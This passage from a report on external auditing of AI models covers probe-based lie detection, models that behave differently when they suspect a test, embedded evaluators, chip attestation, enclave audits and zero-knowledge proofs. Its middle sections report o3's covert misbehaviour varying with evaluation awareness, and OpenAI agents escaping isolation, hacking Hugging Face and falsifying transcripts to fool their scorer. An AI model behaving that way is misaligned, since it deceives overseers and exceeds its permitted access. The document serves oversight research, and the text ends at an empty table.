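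The averages combine very different results for different models. From the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and full access raised those scores by 0.08 and 0.21. On Mistral, deeper layers kept improving the score, and extra transcripts could make up for missing layers. A regulator who based an access rule on Gemma might give auditors of Mistral too little access.

The trained probes did much worse when Goyal and colleagues tested them on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knows something after the user reveals a harmful purpose. With full access and all the training transcripts, the score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to an average of 0.67 on new ones. For one kind, in which a model under similar pressure picks an answer it would not normally give, the score was close to chance on Llama and Mistral. More training transcripts generally lowered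 the scores on new lies, and deeper access sometimes did too, probably because the probe learned details specific to the lies it had trained on. An auditor looking for deception in a new model usually will not know in advance what form the deception takes.

An auditor can therefore make up for missing access with more queries when the outputs already contain the needed information, as they do for a fairness gap. More queries did not help detect swapped answers from predictions alone, and only partly made up for missing access in detecting lies. Charnock and colleagues say that different kinds of access do not appear to be substitutable, and give backdoors as an example. Goyal and colleagues' findings are compatible with this for hidden faults, but suggest that a company could reasonably offer more queries instead of access to internals for some statistical audits.

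The exact figures should not be written into rules. The classifiers in the fairness and swapped-answer tasks have five inputs and fewer than 900 parameters, so the largest probes were over a hundred times bigger than the models they examined, a ratio no auditor could match with a frontier model. The language models were realistic in size, but the test covered only one benchmark, and most of the lies were requested. The experiment also did not test access beyond activations, leaving out fine-tuning, gradients and documents. A better-designed probe might do more with the same resources, so the results are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve.

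### Models that recognise a test

An auditor learns less from questioning a model that behaves differently when it suspects an audit. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing organisation AVERI, that this "evaluation awareness" has made black-box tests for deception unreliable. By May 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reported models speculating in their written reasoning that they might be in a test.

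In an experiment with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the reasoning of the model o3. Removing passages where the model considered that it might be in a test raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. A customer using an ordinary interface could not have run this experiment, because it involves changing the model's reasoning partway through.

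Even auditors who can read a model's reasoning may not be able to tell whether it recognises that it is being tested. When Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% where the model stated it. Anthropic also suppressed the internal patterns associated with this awareness and saw some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to suppress these patterns too if a company does so in its own tests. It also asks for access to raw reasoning, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards, and for access to activations by default wherever there is reasonable suspicion of evaluation awareness.

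Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from these changes, but the o3 result is good evidence that black-box tests can make a model look safer than it is. The evidence for full white-box access is less direct, because the o3 experiment needed editable reasoning, which is much less access than every activation and gradient. Goyal and colleagues also had trouble with unfamiliar lies, which suggests that a detector for evaluation awareness could miss unfamiliar forms of it. Still, activations give evaluators a second source of evidence when they doubt the first, which seems reason enough to provide them for tests of deception.

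The Code also gives some support to Apollo's demand for equal treatment. Its appendix on access for a company's in-house evaluators mentions activations, gradients and token scores where appropriate. An outside evaluator working at AL1 or AL2 could therefore have less access than the employees whose conclusions they are supposed to check.

### Secrecy and staff time

Giving auditors access can expose companies' secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and that a malicious evaluator could misuse a model that doesn't refuse requests. Evaluators who work for several companies might also carry know-how from one to another, even without copying any files.

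The usual reply is that other industries already let outsiders see sensitive material. Financial auditors work under confidentiality rules, and international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. An AI company can keep the weights on its own servers, give evaluators temporary accounts with limited permissions, record what they open, and show them the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Casper and colleagues add that AI companies constantly recruit each other's researchers, who may pass on more know-how than auditors would. They are less sure that, without legal backing, a company could enforce its security rules on auditors as firmly as on its own staff.

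Outside audits also take up the time of employees, who have to set up access, answer questions and supervise visitors, often in the busy weeks before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest common standards, which would shorten negotiations, and one employee to coordinate each audit. Audits would still conflict with release dates. A model can change considerably during a 20-business-day audit, so evaluators may finish testing a version that the company no longer plans to release. A shorter audit avoids this but gives evaluators little time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

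### Auditors inside the companies

Some recent arrangements give auditors access to a company's internal documents and staff instead of broader access through the interface. For a review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the evidence included five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its risk report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

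In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. *An update on independent evaluators* states that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

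A developer's right to redact can matter a great deal even without a veto. When METR assessed in November how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers could therefore see METR's conclusion but not most of the best evidence for it. Bank examiners report confidential findings to an authority that can act on them, whereas METR has no power to act on what it finds.

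The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows what outside investigators can do in a short time under conditions set by the company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models escaped their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests in July. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not known its agents were doing this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

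For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. The scope excluded the earlier incidents during training, the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's internal investigation and planned repairs. The investigators took no payment. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work, and it commented on emphasis and tone. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they marked in the text.

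OpenAI gave the investigators over a thousand unredacted transcripts and enough computing capacity to analyse them quickly. From these they established that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Querying a public model would have revealed far less. But Goyal and colleagues point out that the investigators could not query the main model involved. They therefore could not test their explanations by rerunning it under altered conditions. They had much of the information that AL3 calls for but lacked even the access to the model that AL1 provides.

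The investigation also depended on OpenAI's consent. Goyal and colleagues report that the breach did not trigger California's reporting law, which covers a narrow set of incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. The published result was still substantial, with 91 pages from the outside investigators and 37 in OpenAI's own technical report, by Fortune's count. But outsiders had no right to demand the transcripts, extend the dates or add to the seven questions.

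Wijk and colleagues found another weakness in the evidence, unrelated to OpenAI's terms. Some agents had learned to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they ran, apparently to fool the program that scored their work. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained such falsifications, all small. Even if a company cooperates fully, an auditor who relies on transcripts needs a record that the model could not have altered.

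## How a chip proves its identity and software

The falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face case came from software that the agents could influence, but a chip can supply evidence from a level below that software. Attestation is a chip's signed statement of its identity and the software it is running. Nvidia offers it on its data-centre GPUs as part of confidential computing, a set of features for running work that the machine's operator cannot read. Nvidia introduced these features with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and kept them in the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

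### From a fused key to a checked report

A regulator may want to know whether a developer's server contains a B200 chip running unmodified firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. The chip name that the operating system displays is poor evidence because the developer controls the operating system, so the proof has to start from something the developer cannot change.

Nvidia burns a different secret key into each GPU during manufacture. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, found evidence that only one small security processor inside the GPU can use this key. The GPU signs its reports with an attestation key derived from identities embedded in the silicon. These keys and the circuitry around them form the chip's root of trust, and all its other security claims depend on them. A program that imitates a GPU has no such key, and an H100 cannot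 sign as a B200, but anyone who extracted a B200's key could make either one pass as that B200.

The next step is secure boot. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPU starts with only firmware that has a valid Nvidia signature, and the hardware blocks changes to that firmware until the next reset. This stops the owner from running firmware they have written or altered, for example to report a false identity. But a valid signature does not show that the firmware is up to date, and Nvidia may have signed an old version before anyone noticed a flaw in it.

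Measurement lets a verifier detect old firmware that still has a valid signature. The GPU records values that depend on its loaded firmware and settings, much as a hash depends on a file. Flawed firmware produces a different value from the repaired version, so the verifier can reject the flawed one.

The verifier then sends a fresh random number, and the GPU signs a report containing that number and the measurements. This challenge-response scheme stops the developer from submitting a report recorded before a change. The report describes the chip only at the time of signing, so a regulator has to request a new one for each later check.

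Finally, the verifier checks the report against Nvidia's records. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* describes one service that supplies signed "golden" measurements for genuine products and another that lists withdrawn certificates. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key up to Nvidia, confirms that none has expired or been withdrawn, and compares the report's measurements with the golden values. These checks rule out keys Nvidia never certified and firmware it does not recognise.

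Nvidia runs a cloud service that does all this. Others can run the comparison themselves, but they still need Nvidia's data. For example, Intel's local verifier for Nvidia GPUs fetches the reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. A Chinese inspector checking an American data centre would therefore have to trust an American company on which keys and firmware are genuine.

The results are also easy to misread. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer was surprised that verification still passed after they loaded a modified GPU driver. The reply explained that the "driver" measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. Nvidia's attestation does not check the driver itself, which runs on the CPU. The driver also negotiates the keys that protect data travelling to the GPU, and a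 tampered one could leak them, so something on the CPU side has to verify the driver.

### How a CPU and a GPU form one protected system

A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated area designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or changing the code and data inside it. On a modern server CPU, it is a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a temporary key that the rest of the server's software never receives. It can also sign a report containing a measurement of the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch. If that software includes the GPU driver, the CPU's report covers what the GPU's report leaves out.

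To connect a GPU to the virtual machine, the driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware inside the GPU establish a shared secret key, which they use to encrypt everything that passes between the CPU and GPU. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so encrypted data passes through a shared area called a bounce buffer. Each message carries a tag that exposes tampering, and both ends count messages so that a copied message is rejected if an attacker resends it. Data must be unencrypted inside the GPU for the chip to compute on it, and hardware barriers block outside access to the memory that holds it. The GPU accepts programs only after attestation succeeds.

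A company can use this arrangement to run a secret model on someone else's server. It sends the model encrypted, and a separate key service releases the decryption key only after the attestation checks pass, as Nvidia describes. If an auditor wants a signed hash of the model's weights, software inside the virtual machine could compute it and add it to the CPU's report. A GPU report alone would not be enough, because it contains measurements of firmware, not models.

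The combined system is only as secure as its weaker half. The virtual machine holds the sensitive data before the GPU gets it and has full power to configure the GPU, so Gu and colleagues conclude that breaking into the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection. They list several flaws that researchers have found in both Intel's and AMD's versions, which need firmware or microcode updates to repair. A regulator would have to require current updates for the CPU as well as the GPU.

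### What a valid report leaves open

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists every field in an attestation result, including the hardware model, a unique identifier, the firmware versions, whether secure boot is on, whether debugging is enabled and whether the random number matches. None of the fields gives the chip's location, so a chip smuggled from Virginia to Shenzhen could return the same valid report as before.

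A regulator can use the unique identifiers to count the chips that respond to a challenge. This count gives a minimum for the number of chips in the Commission's formula for training compute, and the hardware model gives their peak speed. Repeated challenges could show how long the chips were in service. The formula also requires utilisation, which the reports don't provide. The reports also don't reveal undeclared chips. A developer with 12,000 chips could declare 10,000 and provide a genuine report for each, leaving the other 2,000 undetected.

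A report also does not establish what the chips are used for. A GPU runs the same firmware whether it trains a weather model or a model that writes malicious software. The CPU's measurement can identify an approved training program, but the program may receive forbidden data after launch. Nvidia tells customers that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself". Evidence about the workload has to come from other records, such as certificates of what a data centre computed.

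The owner can also leave confidential mode off. The setting takes effect at the next reset, and the GPU works normally without it. Unless a rule requires regular reports, a regulator can infer very little from a missing one.

### How many GPUs the protection covers in 2026

Nvidia's documents show that GPU confidential computing now supports workloads spread over several GPUs in a single server. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that it did not yet support workloads on more than one GPU, repeating a claim from an earlier proposal for governance hardware, and concluded that the technology suited small tasks on one GPU better than frontier training.

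| Hardware | Largest protected group | Traffic between the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 8 GPUs in one server | Not encrypted |
| B200 and B300 | 8 GPUs in one server | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack | Protected, according to Nvidia's product page |

Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* lists multi-GPU support for the H100, H200 and B200, and its *Release Notes* for a later version add the B300. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported that NVLink, the fast link between GPUs, did not appear in an eight-GPU confidential machine. After a driver update, a user confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked. The rack-scale claim for Rubin is less well supported, because it comes from a marketing page and the published support tables cover only servers with up to eight GPUs.

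According to Nvidia, attestation on Hopper servers covers both the GPUs and the four switches that connect them. Anyone who can tap the connections between the GPUs can still read the data crossing them. Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits to encrypt that data.

The support requires every GPU in the server to be in confidential mode and to belong to the same virtual machine. Customers cannot divide one GPU into smaller protected parts. These restrictions matter little for a large training run, which normally uses whole servers.

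Frontier training needs far more than eight GPUs. The 10,000-chip cluster from the earlier example would consist of 1,250 eight-GPU servers, each with its own protected system. A verifier could collect 10,000 genuine GPU reports without learning whether the servers worked together on one model or on 1,250 separate jobs. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), confidential mode also blocks the direct route between a GPU's memory and the network. Data going to another server has to pass through both servers' CPUs. Ansari's doubt about frontier training is therefore still partly justified, even though the claim about multiple GPUs no longer holds.

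### What confidential mode costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, tested one server with eight B200s. They ran the same jobs with protection on and off.

| Job | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Answering requests on one GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Answering requests on four GPUs, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Answering requests on eight GPUs, tuned software | About 3% |
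| The same eight-GPU setup with short answers of 256 tokens | About 14% |
| Answering requests on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit arithmetic or a tuned mixture-of-experts model | 11–13% longer per step |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit arithmetic | 24% longer per step |

Protection hardly slows the arithmetic inside the GPU. Most of the slowdown comes from communication, including the commands that the CPU sends to the GPU. Sending one command took about 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model, each step of text generation needed about 185 commands. The extra time per command, about 12 microseconds, lengthened each step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, an increase of about half. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of commands in advance and sending it as one. In a synthetic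 test, this reduced the time with protection from 2.41 times the unprotected time to 1.04 times.

Standard software also loses time in confidential mode because the GPU has to wait while each new token is copied back to the CPU. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker, which removed nearly all of the loss on a single GPU. An operator who turns on confidential mode without making this change could still lose a third of its capacity.

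Encryption between GPUs is harder to avoid. It slowed transfers by roughly 10 to 18%, and GPUs in training exchange results constantly. For a model with 41 billion parameters, it lengthened a training step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, or about 13%. At that rate, the 29-day training run from the earlier example would take almost four days longer. The slowdown for 10,000 chips could be larger, because Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers.

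Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives similar results for answering requests. On B300s running a model with 397 billion parameters, throughput fell by between 1% and 7.5%. Nvidia advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of its 14 test settings reached that figure. Both sets of measurements come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Even so, a slowdown of a few percent for serving a model, or somewhat over 10% for training one, looks tolerable for a company that regulators require to use the feature, though it may discourage a company that has a choice.

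### Protection designed for cloud customers

Nvidia built confidential computing for customers, such as banks and hospitals, that want to use a cloud company's machines without showing the company their data. It is meant to protect customers from the server's operator. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the design should withstand threats including software attacks, replayed messages and "basic physical attacks", such as a device that listens on the connection between CPU and GPU. They exclude sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service.

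One sophisticated attack is to open the chip package and probe its internal connections, which Gu and colleagues consider technically difficult and likely to ruin the chip. Academic teams with physical access to servers have nevertheless broken the guarantees of confidential computing. Intel and AMD responded that they do not claim these products resist such physical attacks.

That is a reasonable limit for a product sold to cloud customers. A large cloud company has little reason to risk its business by taking apart its own servers to read a hospital's files. A government hiding a training run has a much stronger motive, and it may own the chips for years and have plenty to spare. Ansari describes a substantial but narrowing gap between commercial attestation and attestation that could withstand a state with physical access. Enclosures that reveal tampering are one proposed way to close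 it.

Protecting customers' privacy can also conflict with regulation. Nvidia's GPUs contain performance counters, which Ansari notes could be adapted to measure how much computation a chip has done. Nvidia turns these counters off in full confidential mode because someone could use them to infer what a customer is running. A verifier who asks for confidential mode therefore gets better evidence about the firmware but loses a possible source of evidence about compute use. A future chip could perhaps send signed totals to the verifier alone, but the current feature does not.

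Nvidia also offers a version, confidential bare metal, for AI companies that rent whole servers and control all the software on them. It protects against the building's owner, but Nvidia specifies that the tenant's host software and administrators "remain trusted". A regulator checking that tenant would be checking the conduct of those same administrators.

### Recognising a GPU by its timing

Many rented GPUs, especially consumer cards on small marketplaces, give customers no access to attestation. A customer who pays for a new GPU and receives an older one may have only the seller's claim about which model it is. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) tried to identify GPUs with an ordinary program that needs neither special permissions nor a key from the manufacturer.

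A GPU has dozens or hundreds of processing blocks, and each takes a slightly different time to reach each part of the memory. A program measures these times and arranges them in a table that reflects the chip's layout. It then produces a small certificate containing hashes of the measurements, the program and the settings. Anyone can check the certificate without a GPU.

Alpay and Alpay tested five rented GPUs of different models. The timing pattern on an RTX 5090 stayed very stable during six hours at full load, with a block's timing typically varying by 0.09 clock cycles against an average access time of about 350. They also compared the RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000 and assigned all 358 processing blocks to the correct chip from the shape of their timings.

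The 100% score is less impressive than it sounds because the GPUs are different products and even have different numbers of blocks. The experiment did not test whether the method can distinguish two RTX 5090s, which a customer would need in order to detect that the seller had quietly moved a job from one to the other. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for that.

The evidence for recognising a type of chip is more direct. The older V100 showed a single memory system. The H200's 132 blocks split into two groups of 66, with a delay of 31 cycles to reach the other group's memory. The B200 is two pieces of silicon joined together, and its 148 blocks split into two groups of 74 with a delay of 30 cycles. A seller who passed off a V100 as a B200 would have trouble reproducing this pattern on the V100. The certificate can also include network timings as evidence of the GPU's rough location.

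For a regulator, the method's main weakness is that it relies on the honesty of whoever runs the program. Alpay and Alpay assume an honest customer checking a dishonest seller. A developer proving its own compliance would measure its own machines, and it could invent the figures before hashing them because no secret key in the chip signs the result. The method also cannot detect altered firmware, and Alpay and Alpay recommend the manufacturer's attestation wherever it is available.

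## Proving an audit result without revealing the model

A developer announces that its model refused 98% of requests in a test about biological weapons. The developer will not release the weights, because competitors could copy them, and the auditor who wrote the test will not release the questions. The public wants to know that the result came from running the auditor's test, and not an easier one, on the model the developer sells.

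Auditors want to keep their test questions secret because some contain dangerous information, and because a model that saw a test during training scores too well on it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models. An auditor who works through an ordinary interface sends the developer every question in readable form. The developer can promise not to log the questions, but the auditor cannot check whether the promise is kept, and the questions could still reach the training data by accident.

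An enclave audit runs the test inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, that neither the developer nor the auditor can look into. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer runs the test itself and proves the score without showing the weights.

### An audit inside an enclave

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for a developer and an auditor who do not trust each other or the owner of the machine:

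1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. The enclave starts from published software and creates a fresh pair of keys. It signs a report containing a measurement of that software and the public key.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the report. They then encrypt the weights and the test so that only this enclave can decrypt them.
4. The enclave hashes everything it received and runs the test in a sandbox, which keeps a malicious model or test program away from the rest of its software.
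5. The enclave releases one overall score and a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, program and questions. Both go into a public log.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and used it to test Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The prototype had no GPU and little memory, so they compressed the weights to 4 bits each. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks.

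| | Enclave, 4 CPU cores | 4 CPU cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave, 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers in a general-knowledge exam | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU, mostly because the enclave runs on a CPU. The enclave itself reduced speed by only about 10%, but it doubled the price because it needed a larger machine. The 21.7-fold cost overhead that Schnabl and colleagues report is for the unprotected CPU compared with the GPU. The table's figures give about 48-fold for the enclave.

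Compression also means the test ran on a copy. The protocol lets an enclave compress the model and sign a statement linking the hashes of the original and the copy. This proves where the copy came from, but not that it behaves like the original. The exam scores differ by 7.5 points, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to precision and context size.

### A commercial model on a GPU

Trask and colleagues largely overcame the speed problem by using an Nvidia H100 with confidential computing. They report the first audit of this kind to protect both one organisation's proprietary model and another's secret questions. The model was Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running in Google's cloud. AVERI tested it with prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark. MLCommons, an industry consortium, had withheld these prompts so that no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI safety institute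 ran a second test with its own private prompts.

In the AILuminate test, AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's replies, so more than a score left the enclave. Seeing the replies gives auditors better evidence, but a dishonest auditor also has more material to copy.

The code was the hardest part because an auditor has to know that the developer's program will not send the questions out of the enclave, yet the program may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out passages, while a checking tool confirms that the hidden passages call only approved functions that cannot send data out. This works if the hidden code consists entirely of calls to open-source libraries. Gemini's code did not meet this condition, and rewriting it was too much work for the project. AVERI was told that it could not inspect everything and accepted this.

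The pilot also depended heavily on Google. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude against the user. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, and its own service signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders could not build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system from its source code, because the build uses private signing keys. The pilot shows that the arrangement can work with a commercial model, but a regulator that distrusted Google would want another company's cloud or its own verifier.

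Trask and colleagues do not publish the model's size or the running time. The overhead they cite, under 5%, comes from Nvidia and was not measured in the pilot, though it fits measurements of tuned software on newer chips. They consider legal agreements and code review a bigger bottleneck than computing.

### OpenMined's deployments and the right to refuse

The Google pilot used PySyft, an open-source program from the nonprofit OpenMined. A researcher submits a question as code, the owner of the data or model approves it, and the researcher receives the answer. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) analyses two earlier deployments, which the table lists alongside the pilot.

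| Deployment | Question | What left the system | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dailymotion, 2023 | Do recommendations favour sexually suggestive videos? | The result of the approved analysis | Dailymotion |
| Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, 2024 | How does a model answer biology questions? | Test results and certificates showing which code ran | Both sides |
| Google and AVERI, 2026 | How does Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite respond to hazardous prompts? | The model's replies, encrypted for AVERI | Both sides |

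Dailymotion, a French video platform, took part through the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content online. It put its recommendation data on a secure server and gave outside researchers mock data to develop their code with. The researchers found no disproportionate promotion of highly suggestive videos. They never saw the real data, so they had to trust Dailymotion that it was complete.

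The British trial used an enclave to hide the questions from Anthropic and the weights from the institute, although Anthropic could read the test program. Neither the questions nor the weights were actually secret, since the questions were five rows of a public biology dataset and the model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019. Even with so small a test, the run took almost two hours. The trial was a rehearsal of shared control, and the 2026 pilot is much better evidence that companies will trust the method with something valuable.

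In all of these deployments, the company could refuse any question. Beers and Toner argue that once the technology protects companies' secrets, the remaining obstacle is legal, and that legislation could oblige companies to accept important research. They cite a proposed American law that would require social media companies to share information with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. Without such a duty, a company can choose to approve only the questions it expects to pass.

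### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof does not require a protected chip. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them, like the hashes described earlier. It then runs the test and publishes the score with a proof that the committed weights produced it.

To make the proof, the developer's software writes every intermediate number of the calculation into a large grid and attaches rules that the numbers must obey. The rules use only whole numbers, so even rounding needs one. In the version by Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, b is a ÷ c rounded to the nearest whole number if

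2a + c = 2c × b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c.

For 7 ÷ 2, the rule gives 14 + 2 = 4 × 4 + 0, so b is 4. If a developer wrote 3 in the grid instead, r would have to be 4, which is too large.

The proof system then turns the grid into polynomials and expresses the rules as a claim that certain polynomials are equal. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and the proof system picks a random point from 2^124 possibilities, a false claim passes with a probability of about 2^−104, so the verifier can check a few points instead of repeating the calculation. A hash of the developer's commitments determines the points, so the developer cannot choose convenient ones, and anyone can check the proof later. Random numbers mixed into the polynomials prevent the checked points from revealing the weights.

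Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used this method on small image classifiers and a film recommender. Outsiders proposed an audit, and the developer returned the answer with a proof that took about 10 milliseconds to check. One audit asked whether the recommender was suppressing a film, by estimating the film's place in the ranking from random samples. The number of samples needed for an error of at most ε, except with probability δ, is

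n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With δ = 0.1, limiting the error to 5 percentage points takes about 600 samples, and the proof cost $0.42. Limiting it to 1 point takes 25 times as many samples, and that proof cost $10.59. Checking 1,020 training images for copyrighted material cost $108. The most expensive audit, at $8,456, tested how the recommender would have behaved with altered inputs, which required proving two training runs.

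The proofs hid the weights but revealed the model's architecture. They also could not rule out poisoned training data, because a correct calculation on poisoned data still produces a valid proof.

### The largest models proved by 2026

The computation needed to prove a model's answers has fallen quickly. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) described proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters as computationally prohibitive. By November, two systems had proved answers from models of that size and from much larger ones.

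| System and model | Parameters | Proving time | Proof size | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama 2 | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one inference | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable, Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, but the FlashProve figures come from *Sable* (2026) by Solberg, who built the competing system in the table. Llama 4 Maverick, the model used with FlashProve, appears to be the largest whose inference anyone has proved. It uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token, which keeps the work manageable.

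By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token of the answer, which is enough for a multiple-choice question. At Solberg's figure of 111 tokens a second, proving the answers to 1,000 such questions of up to 1,024 tokens each would take about two and a half hours on one H100. Sable checks whole replies, but its proofs leak a little information, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

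Proving still takes far longer than running a model. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve's proving time per GPU is 71 to 93 times the time a server with eight H100s needs to process the same prompt. Solberg reports a ratio of 41 to 50 for Sable, and a cost of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. At that price, proving the results of a fixed test of a few thousand questions costs little compared with the salaries of the people who wrote it.

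A more serious drawback for auditors is that the developer has to see the questions to run them. The auditor can hand them over after the developer has committed to the weights, which stops the developer from training this model on them. The developer could still train its next model on them, so the auditor can't safely reuse them. Another technique, multi-party computation, could hide each side's secrets from the other, but the two sides would have to exchange an enormous amount of data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated that training even an eight-layer image network this way might require 5 petabytes of traffic and cost $450,000.

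### Linking the audited model to the deployed one

A company could submit a cautious model for the audit and sell a different one. The Google pilot does not address this problem, and Trask and colleagues do not describe a way for Gemini's customers to check that they are using the tested model.

Schnabl and colleagues also serve customers from an enclave, so that customers can check that they are using the audited model. This second enclave fetches the audit statement from the public log, hashes the weights the company loads, and stops if the hash differs from the one in the statement. The customer checks the enclave's report before sending an encrypted prompt. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit score. A customer who receives a dangerous answer could use this statement to show a regulator that the answer came from a model that had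 passed the audit.

With zero-knowledge proofs, the customer compares the commitment in the audit proof with the one in the proof of a reply. Proving every reply would be ruinously expensive, but a regulator could demand proofs for a random sample. At Sable's rate, proving 1% of replies would raise the computing bill by about half. As in the earlier sampling example, 300 random proofs would very probably expose a company that used a cheaper model for 1% of its replies. Customers already have the replies, so the company could not change them after learning which ones it had to prove.

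Even an honest company might fail this check. Models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, where the order of operations can slightly change the rounding, but Sable and FlashProve prove the output of a copy that uses whole numbers. In two sets of text, the most likely next token in FlashProve's copy differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. For Sable, the figure was 13.7%. The company would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to customers. Solberg wrote software for this that ran as fast as an ordinary 8-bit version for one user and at 79% of that version's speed with 32 simultaneous requests.

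Song proposes proving the floating-point model directly by checking random pieces of the calculation and allowing for rounding. The default settings can detect a company sending a request to a cheaper model, but not one skipping just under half of the work. Lowering the share of work that can be skipped undetected to a tenth increases the proving workload 6.6 times. Song's main test used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so the approach is much less mature than FlashProve.

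Two products with the same weights can still behave differently, because a company can change the hidden instructions or the filter in front of the model without changing the weights. Song's commitment covers hidden instructions, number formats and the rule for picking tokens, but a separate filter model would need its own commitment. If an audit score depended on a filter, customers need evidence that the filter is still on.

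### Which audits suit each method

| | Enclave audit | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
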